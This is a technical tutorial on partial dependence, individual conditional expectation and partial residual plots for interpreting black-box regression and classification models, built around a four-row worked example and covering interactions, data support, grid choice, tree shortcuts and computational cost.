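# Partial dependence, ICE and partial residual plots for black-box regression and classification models

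## What the plots are asked to show

Partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and partial residual plots show how a model's predictions change with one of its inputs. Analysts draw them for regression models, which predict a number such as a price, and for classification models, which predict a category or its probability. The plots are most useful when the model has no formula that a person could read. A random forest averages the output of many decision trees, a boosted ensemble adds up small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. These models often predict well, but they have no single coefficient that describes an input's effect.

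Friedman (2001) proposed the partial dependence plot in *Greedy Function Approximation*. It shows, for each value of one input, the average prediction when every observation is given that value. The ICE plot, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, shows one curve per observation instead of the average. Partial residual plots, which add the observed outcomes to the curve as points, are much older. Ezekiel developed them for linear regression in 1924, and Larsen and McCleary rediscovered them in 1972. *Visualization of Regression Models Using visreg* (Breheny and Burchett, 2017) extended them to any model that makes predictions.

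Partial dependence is still a standard tool. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists it among the most popular techniques for interpreting a model. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) also call it widely used in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, but add that every partial dependence curve is only an estimate whose sources of error remain largely unexplored.

### A model reduced to its predictions

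A model's inputs are called its features. The feature of interest is the one on the plot's horizontal axis, and the others are the remaining features. The prediction function, f, is the fitted model treated only as a rule that turns feature values into a prediction.

The parameters of a simple model can be interpreted directly. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare two models of the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students. A linear model with one feature, the student's grade in Portuguese, has a slope of 0.77, so each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics. A neural network with all the available features cuts the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted in this way. A large weight in the middle of the network may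 raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

A model in this position is usually called a *black box*. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) defines the black-box setting as one where the interpreter can query the model but cannot see its internal structure. Sometimes that structure is secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) mentions COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, whose workings are the property of a private company. More often, the model is too large to understand. Anyone with a random forest on their own computer can print every split of every tree, but they will learn little from the printout about how the forest makes its predictions.

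A tool that only queries the model avoids both obstacles. It takes a table of feature values, changes one column, passes the table to the model and records the predictions. No step refers to a tree, a weight or a coefficient, so the same procedure works on a forest and on a neural network. Friedman introduced partial dependence in a paper about boosted trees, but he noted that it could be used with any black-box method.

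Breheny and Burchett describe how this works in practice in the statistical programming language R. Thousands of R packages exist, many with their own type of model, and no team of programmers could know the details of them all. By convention, though, a modelling package supplies a `predict` function that accepts new feature values and returns predictions. Their package, visreg, calls that function without relying on its internal workings. The manual for the July 2026 version (Breheny, 2026, *visreg*) lists random forests alongside linear and survival models.

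Checking whether a model's predictions are right requires the observed outcomes as well as queries to the model. The residual is the observed outcome minus the prediction, so a positive residual means the model predicted too low. Partial dependence and ICE curves don't use residuals, so a badly wrong model can produce curves as smooth and convincing as those of a good one. Partial residual plots use residuals to place points around the curve. When a model type provides no residuals, visreg draws only the curve.

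### Four rows to work with

A very small example will serve for all the plots. It has two features: x1, which takes the values 1 to 4, and x2, which is either 0 or 1. The prediction function is

f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 − 4·x1·x2

and the data consist of four observations.

| Row | x1 | x2 | Observed y | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 13 | 14 | −1 |
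| C | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

For row C, for instance, the prediction is 10 + 6 − 12 = 4 and the observed outcome is 5, so the residual is +1. Unlike with a real black box, readers can see the formula here and check each plot against what the model computes.

### Additive functions and interactions

A prediction function is additive when it is a sum of one-feature functions:

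f(x1, …, xp) = c + g1(x1) + … + gp(xp)

Here c is a constant and each g depends on a single feature. In an additive model, a feature's effect doesn't depend on the values of the other features. If an extra room adds 20,000 to the predicted price of a cottage, it also adds 20,000 to the predicted price of a villa with the same number of rooms.

An interaction is a departure from additivity, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. To test for one, move the feature of interest from a to b while the remaining features stay at u, then make the same move while they stay at v, and compare the two changes. An interaction is present if, for some choice of these values,

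[f(b, v) − f(a, v)] − [f(b, u) − f(a, u)] ≠ 0

In the four-row model, increasing x1 from 1 to 2 raises the prediction from 12 to 14 when x2 is 0, but lowers it from 8 to 6 when x2 is 1. The difference between these changes, −4, is the coefficient of the product term. Because x1 has a slope of +2 in one group and −2 in the other, no single number describes its effect.

A single curve can show the whole shape of one feature's effect even when f is not fully additive. Friedman and Goldstein et al. both point to the case where f is the sum of a function of the feature of interest and a function of all the other features. The other features can then interact with each other in any way, because they only shift the curve up or down without changing its shape. If the feature of interest interacts with any of them, its curve can have different shapes for different observations, and a single line has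 to summarize those shapes.

Additivity also depends on the scale of the prediction. Two features that multiply each other interact, but if both are positive, the logarithm of their product is the sum of their logarithms. This matters for classifiers, whose output an analyst may plot as a probability p or as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p).

Boosted trees with a single split each form an additive model, which has no interactions, because each tree uses at most one feature. Friedman used this to look for interactions in a data set of 13,317 garnets, where the task was to predict titanium dioxide concentration from other chemical concentrations and the geological setting. With single-split trees and a squared-error criterion, the average absolute error on test data was 0.58 times that of the best constant guess. Allowing a second split per tree reduced this to 0.48, which Friedman took as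 a sign of interactions. The strongest he found was between gallium and zirconium. The prediction hardly depended on either element when the other was at its lowest values, but depended on it increasingly as the other rose. Real interactions are often gradual like this, and less extreme than the reversal of sign in the four-row model.

### Data support

Interactions belong to the model. Correlation between features belongs to the data, and it causes trouble of a different kind.

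In a chart of homes with floor area on the horizontal axis and number of rooms on the vertical axis, the points would form an upward-sloping band, because large homes tend to have many rooms. The upper-left and lower-right corners would be empty. The data would include no 30-square-metre flat with nine rooms and no 400-square-metre house with one, even though 30 square metres and nine rooms are each ordinary values on their own.

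The band is the data support, the region of feature combinations in which training data occur. Predicting outside it is extrapolation. The model still returns a number for the nine-room flat, but no training observation directly influenced that number. Any method that changes one column of a table and leaves the rest alone is liable to produce such cases. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) criticizes methods that shuffle one feature's values among the observations for this reason, and finds that they place significant weight on extrapolated predictions when features are dependent. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, report that explanation tools in general still often have difficulty with the highly correlated inputs of engineering problems.

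In the four-row example, x1 and x2 have a correlation of about 0.89. Low values of x1 occur only with x2 = 0 and high values only with x2 = 1, so half of the eight possible combinations never occur. For one of these missing combinations, x1 = 4 with x2 = 0, the model predicts 18, although no observed outcome is above 13.

We cannot tell from the data whether the prediction of 18 is wrong. A second model that ignores x2 and predicts 12, 14, 4 and 2 when x1 is 1, 2, 3 and 4 matches the original on every row, so it has the same residuals. This second model is additive, and at x1 = 4 and x2 = 0 it predicts 2, while the original predicts 18. No check of accuracy on these four rows could distinguish the two models, but they would look very different in a plot that uses predictions at the missing combinations. This is why the example combines correlation with an interaction, either of which is easier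 to handle alone.

### Three questions for one curve

People use these plots to learn what the model does, what pattern the data contain, or what would happen if someone changed the feature. Freiesleben and colleagues suspect that many disputes over interpretation methods come from confusion about the goal. They separate model audit, which aims to learn about the model, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, also treat causality separately, as the question of how much the outcome itself would change after an intervention.

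A medical case that Zhao and Hastie retell shows how far the answers can diverge. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported on models that predict the risk of death among patients with pneumonia. One algorithm learned the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die. The rule correctly describes both the model, which assigns these patients a lower risk, and the records, in which they died less often. The reason was that existing policy sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the rule to justify treating them less urgently, patients could have died.

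An audit concerns only the model's behaviour, and even unrealistic inputs can be relevant. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that once a model is in use, regulators and users may want to know how it performs on hypothetical cases far from the training data. In an audit of the four-row model, 18 is the right answer for x1 = 4 and x2 = 0.

Someone who wants the pattern in the data needs more than that. The target is now the true function, which Heiß and colleagues define as the average outcome at given feature values, and the model only approximates it. Between rows A and B, the prediction rises by 2 while the observed outcome stays at 13. Two rows are too few to establish a slope, but they illustrate how a curve can describe the model accurately and still misdescribe the data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want several rounds of audit and improvement before anyone draws scientific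 conclusions from a model.

According to *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024), the effect of changing a model's input reflects associations in the data and does not, in general, indicate causality in real life. Readers of a plot easily assume that it shows what would happen if the feature were changed in the world, because the horizontal axis looks like a dial they could turn.

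The choice of question also affects the calculation, because it determines which values the other features should take. Suppose x1 goes from 2 to 4 in row B. An auditor can hold x2 at 0 and see the prediction rise from 14 to 18. An analyst of the data will notice that x1 = 4 occurs only with x2 = 1, where the prediction is 2. For someone who plans to change x1 in reality, the relevant prediction depends on whether x2 would change as a result, which the four rows are not enough to establish. If x2 were a safety valve that opens whenever x1 passes 2.5, the relevant prediction would be 2, and if x2 had nothing to do with x1, it would be 18, provided the model is right about a combination that nobody has observed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues, for a related family of methods, that no choice of this kind is right in general and that it should depend on the application.

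## Computing a partial dependence curve

In the four-row model, a higher x1 raises the prediction for some rows and lowers it for others. A partial dependence curve replaces these separate effects with their average. Friedman defined its height at a given value of the feature of interest as the expected prediction when the remaining features follow their marginal distribution, which is the distribution they have in the population as a whole. If x1 is the feature of interest and u stands for all the remaining features together, then

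PD(x1) = E[f(x1, u)] = ∫ f(x1, u) p(u) du

where p(u) is the marginal density of the remaining features. Since p(u) is unknown in practice, the analyst estimates the expectation with an average over n rows of data, where u₁, …, uₙ are the remaining features of each row:

PD(x1) ≈ [f(x1, u₁) + … + f(x1, uₙ)] / n

The average at each value of x1 uses all n rows, including rows whose own x1 is far from that value. Friedman also considered averaging only over the observations that have that value, but pointed out that the resulting curve would mix the effect of x1 with the effects of any features correlated with it.

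### The steps

Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, a paper on the R package of the same name, describes the calculation as a short loop. With the choice of grid added, it has five steps:

1. Choose a grid, the list of values of the feature of interest at which to compute the curve.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the whole column of the feature of interest with the first grid value. Leave the other columns alone.
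3. Pass the copy to the model and collect one prediction per row.
4. Average the predictions. This is the height of the curve at that grid value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other grid value, then plot the averages against the grid.

For x1 in the four-row example, with the grid 1, 2, 3, 4, the loop produces sixteen predictions.

| x1 set to | Row A | Row B | Row C | Row D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
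| 1 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The curve is a flat line at 10, even though every row's prediction changes by 2 for each unit of x1. Someone who saw only the curve would conclude that the model ignores x1. Half of the sixteen predictions are extrapolations.

The same loop for x2 gives an average prediction of 15 when x2 is 0 and 5 when x2 is 1. Judging by the two plots, x2 has a large effect on the prediction and x1 has none.

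### What survives the averaging

The flat line is a consequence of the interaction. If the model has the form f(x1, u) = g(x1) + h(u), every row contributes the same g(x1), and the average is

PD(x1) = g(x1) + average of h(u)

The second term doesn't depend on x1, so the curve is g moved up or down by a constant. Its shape is right even if x1 is strongly correlated with the other features. Its level has no separate meaning, because adding a constant to g and subtracting it from h doesn't change any prediction. *Function Trees* (2024) therefore centres each curve to have mean zero over the data.

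Friedman found a real case close to this ideal when he modelled the income of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from thirteen other survey answers. Larger trees barely improved on trees with a single split (the relative error fell from 0.60 to 0.59 at best with squared-error boosting), so he used the additive model built from single-split trees. Its partial dependence plots therefore describe each feature's contribution completely. The plot for age rises until ages 45 to 54, then falls.

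Now suppose that the model is purely multiplicative, f(x1, u) = g(x1) · h(u). Then

PD(x1) = g(x1) · average of h(u)

and the curve is g stretched or shrunk by a constant factor. Friedman counts this as a complete description too, but there is an exception: if h averages to zero, the curve is flat whatever g looks like, and if the average is negative, the curve is upside down. The four-row model is an instance of the exception. Its formula can be rearranged as

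f(x1, x2) = 10 + x1 · (2 − 4·x2)

This is 10 plus x1 times a factor that equals +2 in rows A and B and −2 in rows C and D. The factor averages to zero.

For interactions of any form, the difference between two points on the curve is still easy to interpret:

PD(b) − PD(a) = average over the rows of [f(b, uᵢ) − f(a, uᵢ)]

Each rise or fall in the curve is the average of the changes in the individual rows' predictions, so the result depends on which rows are in the data. In the four-row model, the slope of the curve is 2 − 4m, where m is the share of rows with x2 = 1. The slope is 0 when m is one half, but the same model would give a slope of +1 if m were one quarter and −1 if m were three quarters.

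A sloping curve can be just as incomplete. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example f = x1 + 2·x1·x2, where both features have mean zero. The partial dependence curve for x1 is a straight line with slope 1, which doesn't show that the slope is 3 for an observation with x2 = 1 and −1 for one with x2 = −1.

### Choosing the grid

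The most thorough grid contains every value the predictor takes in the data, but this is often wasteful. Greenwell's example uses housing data for 506 census tracts around Boston. The average number of rooms takes 446 distinct values there, and he gets very reasonable results from far fewer points.

Evenly spaced points are the usual default. They're easy to read and treat every part of the axis alike, but most of them can fall where there are no data. Suppose 999 people earn between 10,000 and 200,000 a year and one earns 10 million. If 100 evenly spaced points cover the full range, they are about 101,000 apart, and only two of them fall between 10,000 and 200,000.

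One remedy is to trim the ends of the grid. By default, the standard Python tool, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence*, places 100 evenly spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles, or fewer if the feature has fewer distinct values. Rows with extreme values still count in every average, but the plot omits the tails, which may matter most to someone studying, say, very high blood pressure. Since version 1.7, users can also supply their own list of values.

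Another remedy is a quantile grid, which places the points so that roughly equal numbers of observations lie between neighbours. Heiß and colleagues cite a recommendation to prefer such grids for partial dependence. The curve is then most detailed where the model had the most training data. In a sparse region, though, the points may be so far apart that much of the plotted line is interpolated rather than computed from the model.

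Any grid can miss a narrow feature of the curve. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, imagine a model of television audiences with a spike between 11:30 and 13:00. A grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses the spike. Their harder case is a model that has learned to predict a higher risk of fraud for people who leave their salary at a form's default of 60,000. Even a thousand grid points might miss an effect at that single value.

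The curve can be computed exactly for tree ensembles. Their predictions can change only where some tree splits on the feature, so one evaluation per interval between neighbouring split thresholds is enough. In a fraud data set, Wettenstein and colleagues recovered the complete step function for the transaction amount from 66 points, while 100 evenly spaced points still blurred the jumps. However, large ensembles can have thousands of thresholds per feature, and the method doesn't work for neural networks, which have no split thresholds.

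For a categorical feature, the analyst computes one average per category instead of using a grid. The averages are drawn as bars, as Friedman did, because a line would suggest an order that the categories don't have. In the four-row example, x2 would get two bars, at 15 and 5. Some models require the user to convert a categorical feature into 0/1 columns, one per category. These columns must change together. If a home is in the south, setting "region = north" to 1 without setting "region = south" to 0 places it in both regions.

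The plot should show where the data are, whatever grid is used. Friedman put small marks along the horizontal axis at the deciles, which divide the observations into ten equal groups, and Greenwell's package can add the minimum and maximum. Where two adjacent marks are far apart, a long stretch of the curve is based on a tenth of the data. The marks describe only one feature, so they don't show missing combinations such as x1 = 4 with x2 = 0.

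### Choosing the rows and the summary

The rows in the average should represent the population the curve is meant to describe. Liu and colleagues mention a fraud model that a company will apply to future customers. The features of those customers are unknown, so current customers have to stand in for them. Scikit-learn accepts a weight for each row, which can correct for a sample with too many people of one kind. Weighting can change the shape of the curve as well as its level, as the changing slope in the four-row model showed.

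Practitioners disagree about whether to average over the rows used to train the model or over rows held out from training. Holdout rows are better in theory, because an overfitted model may behave unusually on its own training data. In simulations with several kinds of data and model, Heiß and colleagues found that the bias from using training rows was negligible and that having more rows usually mattered more. Cross-validation, which fits the model several times and leaves out a different part of the data each time, also reduced the variation due to fitting, especially for models that overfit. Cross-validation is better suited to studying the data than to auditing one particular model.

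Using fewer rows saves time but adds noise. At any grid value, the variance of the average is the variance of the individual predictions divided by the number of rows. For example, if the four-row model is applied to a large population in which half the members have x2 = 1, the predictions at x1 = 4 are 18 or 2, with a standard deviation of 8. An average over 100 random rows then has a standard error of 0.8, and an average over 400 has a standard error of 0.4. Heiß and colleagues show that, without interactions, this noise moves the whole curve up or down and disappears after centring.

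Liu and colleagues used 96 public data sets to test how well small samples work. They split the predictions of boosted trees into effects of single features and interactions, then compared the average size of the leading effects in the small samples with the size in the full data. With 50 rows, the size was off by more than 30% in 18 data sets, and with 100 rows, it was off by that much in 9. They suggest computing the curves with 100 rows, then with 200, and checking that the two versions agree.

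A simpler mistake is to average over the wrong data. If the user supplies none, Greenwell's package tries to retrieve the training data from the fitted model or from the user's session, where the data may have changed since the model was fitted. He therefore advises always passing the data explicitly.

Greenwell's package also lets users replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, and its current guide, R-universe's *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves*, includes code for a 10% trimmed mean. These summaries are less sensitive to a few extreme predictions. They still recover the shape of an additive effect, because adding g(x1) to every prediction adds it to the median too. They are harder to interpret when there are interactions, because a change in the median is not generally the median of the individual changes. They also do not solve the problem of the flat line, because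 the median of 2, 2, 18 and 18 is 10, the same as the mean.

### The cost

Every point on the curve requires a prediction for every row. With 10,000 rows and 100 grid points, one feature takes a million predictions, and twenty features take twenty million. In the Boston example, using all 446 room values requires 446 × 506 = 225,676 predictions, compared with 15,180 for a grid of 30.

Computing partial dependence for a small forest takes seconds. Wettenstein and colleagues timed it for a boosted ensemble of 100 trees on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features. With five values per feature, scikit-learn's general method took 58.5 minutes to compute the curves for all the features. They estimated that 100 values per feature would take 19 hours.

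### A shortcut for trees

Friedman also described a much faster method for trees that makes no pass over the data. For a given grid value, it starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the feature of interest, it follows the branch for the grid value and leaves the weight unchanged. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the fraction of training observations that went that way. The result is the weighted sum of the leaf predictions.

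In the fraud example, scikit-learn's version of this shortcut took 3.3 seconds instead of 58.5 minutes. But the shortcut only approximates the average over rows, and a small tree for the four-row data shows why. Suppose the tree first splits on whether x1 is above 1.5. It predicts 13 for rows where x1 is 1.5 or less. It splits the remaining rows on x2, predicting 13 when x2 is 0 and 3 when x2 is 1. Each prediction is the average observed outcome in its group.

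Set x1 to 4 in every row. Rows A and B now get a prediction of 13 and rows C and D get 3, so the partial dependence is 8. The shortcut goes down the branch for high x1 and reaches the split on x2. Only B, C and D arrived there during training, and two of these three have x2 = 1. It therefore computes

1/3 · 13 + 2/3 · 3 ≈ 6.33

The weights come from rows that already have a high x1, so the curve picks up some of the correlation between the features. A tree that split on x2 first could make the same predictions everywhere, but its weights would be one half each and the shortcut would return 8. Liu and colleagues object that two models with identical predictions can get different explanations. When they applied the shortcut to the 96 data sets, the size of at least one leading effect was off by more than 30% in 33 of them. Unlike the noise from a small sample, this error doesn't vanish as the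 data grow.

The difference matters in practice because scikit-learn uses the shortcut, which it calls "recursion", by default whenever the model supports it. That includes its random forests for regression and its gradient boosting models. Scikit-learn's user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, explains that the user's data then determine only the grid, while the weights come from the training data. If the user passes in holdout rows, the curve doesn't average over them. For classifiers, the shortcut also plots the model's internal score instead of probabilities. Setting the method to "brute" restores the ordinary average over rows.

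Newer algorithms make this compromise unnecessary for many tree models. FastPD, by Liu and colleagues, first records which rows would reach each leaf of a tree if the tree ignored its splits on the feature of interest. It can then look up the exact average for any grid value without another pass over the data. Wettenstein and colleagues timed FastPD and their own WOODELF++ on the fraud data with 100 values per feature. FastPD took 99 seconds and WOODELF++ about 15, compared with an estimated 19 hours for scikit-learn.

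### Models with expensive predictions

No such shortcut helps with tabular foundation models, for which prediction is the expensive part. TabPFN, a prominent example, is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on synthetic tables. It doesn't fit new parameters to a user's data. Instead, it processes the training table together with the new rows and predicts their outcomes directly. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the cost of one call grows in proportion to

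N_c · (N_c + N_q)

where N_c is the number of training rows and N_q the number of rows to predict.

The ordinary loop is inefficient because it makes one call per grid value and processes the training table again each time. With 1,000 training rows, 300 rows in the average and 100 grid values, it takes 100 × 1,000 × 1,300 = 130 million units of computation by this formula. If there is enough memory, stacking all 100 modified copies into one table of 30,000 rows reduces this to 1,000 × 31,000 = 31 million, less than a quarter as much. Recent versions of TabPFN can also store the processed training table and reuse it, which avoids the repeated work without requiring one very large call.

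In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) adapted partial dependence and related methods to such models. Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* recommends bundling rows in this way. It reports that measuring feature importance for TabICL, a similar model, took 104 seconds on a laptop for 26 rounds of predictions on 300 test rows. At about 4 seconds per round, a partial dependence curve with 100 grid values would take nearly seven minutes for one feature.

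According to the documentation from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, scikit-learn's partial dependence tools work with the model without an adapter. On the company's cloud service, every predicted row counts towards the user's usage, so the default of 100 grid values leads to high usage. A curve with 20 values and 100 rows needs 2,000 predictions instead of 30,000, and repeating it with 200 rows to check the result adds another 4,000.

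## Drawing one curve per observation

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot keeps the separate predictions that a partial dependence curve averages. If uᵢ stands for the remaining features of observation i, its ICE curve is

ICEᵢ(x1) = f(x1, uᵢ)

The analyst runs the partial dependence loop without averaging and joins each row's predictions with a line. *midr* (2025) and the textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* call a single line a ceteris paribus curve, from the Latin for "other things equal".

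The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, because its formula averages their values at each x1. The shortcut for trees is different, because it never makes a prediction for an individual row. Scikit-learn can therefore draw ICE curves only with its "brute" method. For a tree model with correlated features, the average line may move a little when the user adds the individual curves to the plot, because the method changes.

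In the four-row example, the plot seems to contain only two lines because rows with the same x2 have identical curves. Rows A and B share the line 10 + 2·x1, and rows C and D share the line 10 − 2·x1. The average curve is flat because the slopes of +2 and −2 cancel.

### A simulated interaction

Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE plots with a simulation of the same problem. They generated 1,000 observations from

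Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if X3 is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The three features were independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted boosted trees with an interaction depth of 3, which lets a single tree combine all three features, and chose the number of trees by cross-validation.

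The partial dependence curve for X2 was nearly flat, although for every observation X2 matters more to the outcome than X1 does. In the ICE plot, the curves were roughly straight lines that rose for some observations and fell for others.

The flat average follows from the formula. Set X2 to the same value x for everyone and take the expectation over the other two features:

PD(x) = 0.2·E[X1] − 5x + 10x·P(X3 ≥ 0)

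X1 has mean zero and X3 is at least 0 with probability one half, so the partial dependence at x is −5x + 5x = 0. An observation's curve has a slope of −5 if X3 is below 0 and +5 otherwise.

In a sample, the groups are only approximately equal in size. With 1,000 observations, the share with X3 ≥ 0 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the average slope has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too small to notice next to individual slopes of 5.

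### Parallel, fanning and crossing curves

Readers can interpret an ICE plot by comparing the vertical gap between two curves at different values of x1, the plotted feature. If the model has the form g(x1) + h(u), where u is the remaining features, the gap between the curves of observations i and j is h(uᵢ) − h(uⱼ) everywhere. The curves are then parallel, which means they have the same shape, not necessarily a straight line, and differ only in height. If they coincide, the remaining features make no difference to the predictions for these observations.

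Goldstein and colleagues checked this with data from Y = X1² + X2 + noise. They fitted a smooth additive model with an extra term for the product of X1 and X2, so the model could fit an interaction that didn't exist. The ICE curves for X1 were parabolas of similar shape at different heights, so they concluded that the extra term contributed little. The partial dependence curve alone could not have shown this, because very different curves can also average to a parabola.

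When the gap changes, the feature of interest interacts with at least one other feature in the model. In the four-row example, the gap between rows A and C grows from 4 at x1 = 1 to 16 at x1 = 4. The curves fan out without crossing within the range of the data.

Crossing curves are the most noticeable sign of an interaction, but whether curves cross depends on their heights as well as their shapes. If the model had an additional term, +6·x2, the curve of C and D would move up to 14, 12, 10, 8 and cross the curve of A and B at x1 = 1.5. The interaction would be exactly as strong as before. However, a crossing means that the order of the predictions changes. In this example, the model would predict more for C than for A to the left of 1.5 and less to the right. The change in order matters if someone uses the predictions to rank people.

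Real plots usually contain a mixture of curve shapes. In scikit-learn's example model of bicycle rentals, some temperature curves stay flat while others fall above 35 degrees. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a clinical model in which predicted risk rises sharply between two types of chest pain for some patients but not for others. It also warns that such differences can come from noise or overfitting.

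### Centring the curves

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare. Parallel curves also look closer together where they are steep, because the eye tends to judge the shortest distance between two lines instead of the vertical one. A centred ICE plot, or c-ICE plot, removes the differences in height. The analyst picks a reference value x* of the feature of interest and subtracts each curve's own height at that value:

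c-ICEᵢ(x1) = f(x1, uᵢ) − f(x*, uᵢ)

All curves now meet at zero at x*. Elsewhere, the height of a curve is the change in that observation's prediction since x*. If there are no interactions with the feature of interest, all the centred curves merge into one line. If there are, the gap between two centred curves is

[f(x1, uᵢ) − f(x*, uᵢ)] − [f(x1, uⱼ) − f(x*, uⱼ)]

which is the same difference of differences that defines an interaction.

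Goldstein and colleagues plotted a random forest's predictions of home prices around Boston against age, a feature that measures how old the homes in a census tract are. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, and the uncentred curves were too tightly stacked to compare. Centring the curves at the lowest age made it clear that they spread upwards and downwards, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of observed prices. In the same data, R-universe's centred curves for the number of rooms stay together up to about 6.5 rooms and then diverge.

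The choice of reference value can change the picture considerably, as the four-row example shows.

| Version | Rows A and B, at x1 = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rows C and D, at x1 = 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Centred at x1 = 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, −2, −4, −6 |
| Centred at x1 = 4 | −6, −4, −2, 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| Centred at each curve's mean | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3, 1, −1, −3 |

The curves spread apart to the right when the reference is at 1 and converge to the right when it is at 4. They cross in the middle when each is centred at its mean, although the original curves never cross. Only the rate at which the gap changes, 4 per unit of x1, is the same in every version.

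Where the fan is wide depends on the reference, so readers can easily mistake the wide part for the place where the interaction happens. Goldstein and colleagues' simulation shows this when X3 is plotted. Under the true formula, an observation's outcome is constant except for a jump of 10·X2 when X3 reaches 0. If the reference is −1, all the curves lie on the zero line in the left half of the plot and are spread out in the right half. If the reference is +1, the spread is in the left half. In both plots the interaction acts only at 0, where the spread begins or ends.

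A bad reference value can also create a false impression of heterogeneity. Suppose two curves are parallel except at x*, where too few training observations have left one 3 units too low. After centring, they are 3 units apart everywhere else. Goldstein and colleagues found the minimum or maximum of the feature easiest to interpret, but data are often thinnest there. Scikit-learn centres at the first value on its grid, by default the 5th percentile. The R package ICEbox lets users choose the percentile (Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich, 2022, *Individual Conditional Expectation Plot Toolbox*, the package manual). Drawing the plot with two different reference values is an easy way to check for this problem.

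*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) instead subtracts each curve's mean over the grid, as in the last row of the table. One odd value then has little influence on the rest of the curve. But the heights are harder to describe, since "three above this row's average prediction" means less to most readers than "six more than at x1 = 1".

### Plotting the slopes

A derivative ICE plot, or d-ICE plot, shows where along the horizontal axis the curves differ. Its vertical axis shows the slope of each ICE curve. The analyst estimates the slope at every grid point and draws one line of slopes per observation. The estimate is usually the difference between neighbouring predictions divided by the distance between their grid points. A second panel underneath shows the standard deviation of the slopes at each grid point.

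Plotting slopes removes differences in height without needing a reference value, because adding a constant to a curve doesn't change its slope. If the model has no interactions involving the feature of interest, all the lines coincide and the standard deviation of the slopes is zero. In the four-row example, A and B share a horizontal line at +2, and C and D share one at −2. The mean slope is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2.3 (with n − 1 in the denominator). A mean slope near zero with a large standard deviation indicates effects that cancel when averaged.

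In the simulation, the standard deviation in Goldstein and colleagues' d-ICE plot for X3 peaks at 0, as it should. They call the narrow interval from −0.025 to 0.025, where the slopes vary strongly, the region of interaction. For the age of homes around Boston, the slopes are close to zero below about 60 and both positive and negative above it.

Trees make these plots jagged. A tree's prediction is constant between two splits and jumps at each split, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. The small tree from the previous section predicts 13 for row C when x1 is below 1.5 and 3 when it is above. Across that jump, the estimated slope is −10 if the grid points are 1 apart, −100 if they are 0.1 apart and −1,000 if they are 0.01 apart. A finer grid only makes this spike taller, although it usually improves an estimate of a slope. A forest or boosted ensemble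 adds up many such steps, so its d-ICE lines have many spikes whose height depends on the grid.

ICEbox deals with this by smoothing each curve before computing the differences. This makes the plot readable, but the smoother then partly determines each peak's height and width, so a peak's location is more trustworthy than its height. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, an older chapter of the textbook mentioned above, calls d-ICE plots slow to compute and "rather impractical".

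*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) argues for replacing derivatives with the change in prediction over a step of meaningful size, such as one room or ten years. This change is the vertical distance between two points on an ICE curve, and it is exact for any model. For row C of the small tree, moving x1 from 1 to 2 changes the prediction by −10, whatever the grid. However, a single difference does not show the shape of the curve between the two points, and a large step can take an observation outside the data support.

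### Colouring by a second feature

None of these plots shows which feature makes the curves differ, but one way to look for it is to colour each curve by the observation's value of a second feature. ICEbox gives each value its own colour when that feature has ten or fewer values, and otherwise shades the curves from light to dark. In the four-row example, colouring by x2 gives the rising and falling lines different colours.

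In the Boston forest, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves for age by whether a tract's homes had more rooms than the median. Predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes were large and fall where they were small. They also coloured the curves for pH by alcohol content in a neural network that predicts the quality of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The average curve rose in a straight line, which described high-alcohol wines fairly well, but for many low-alcohol wines the predicted quality fell over much of the pH range.

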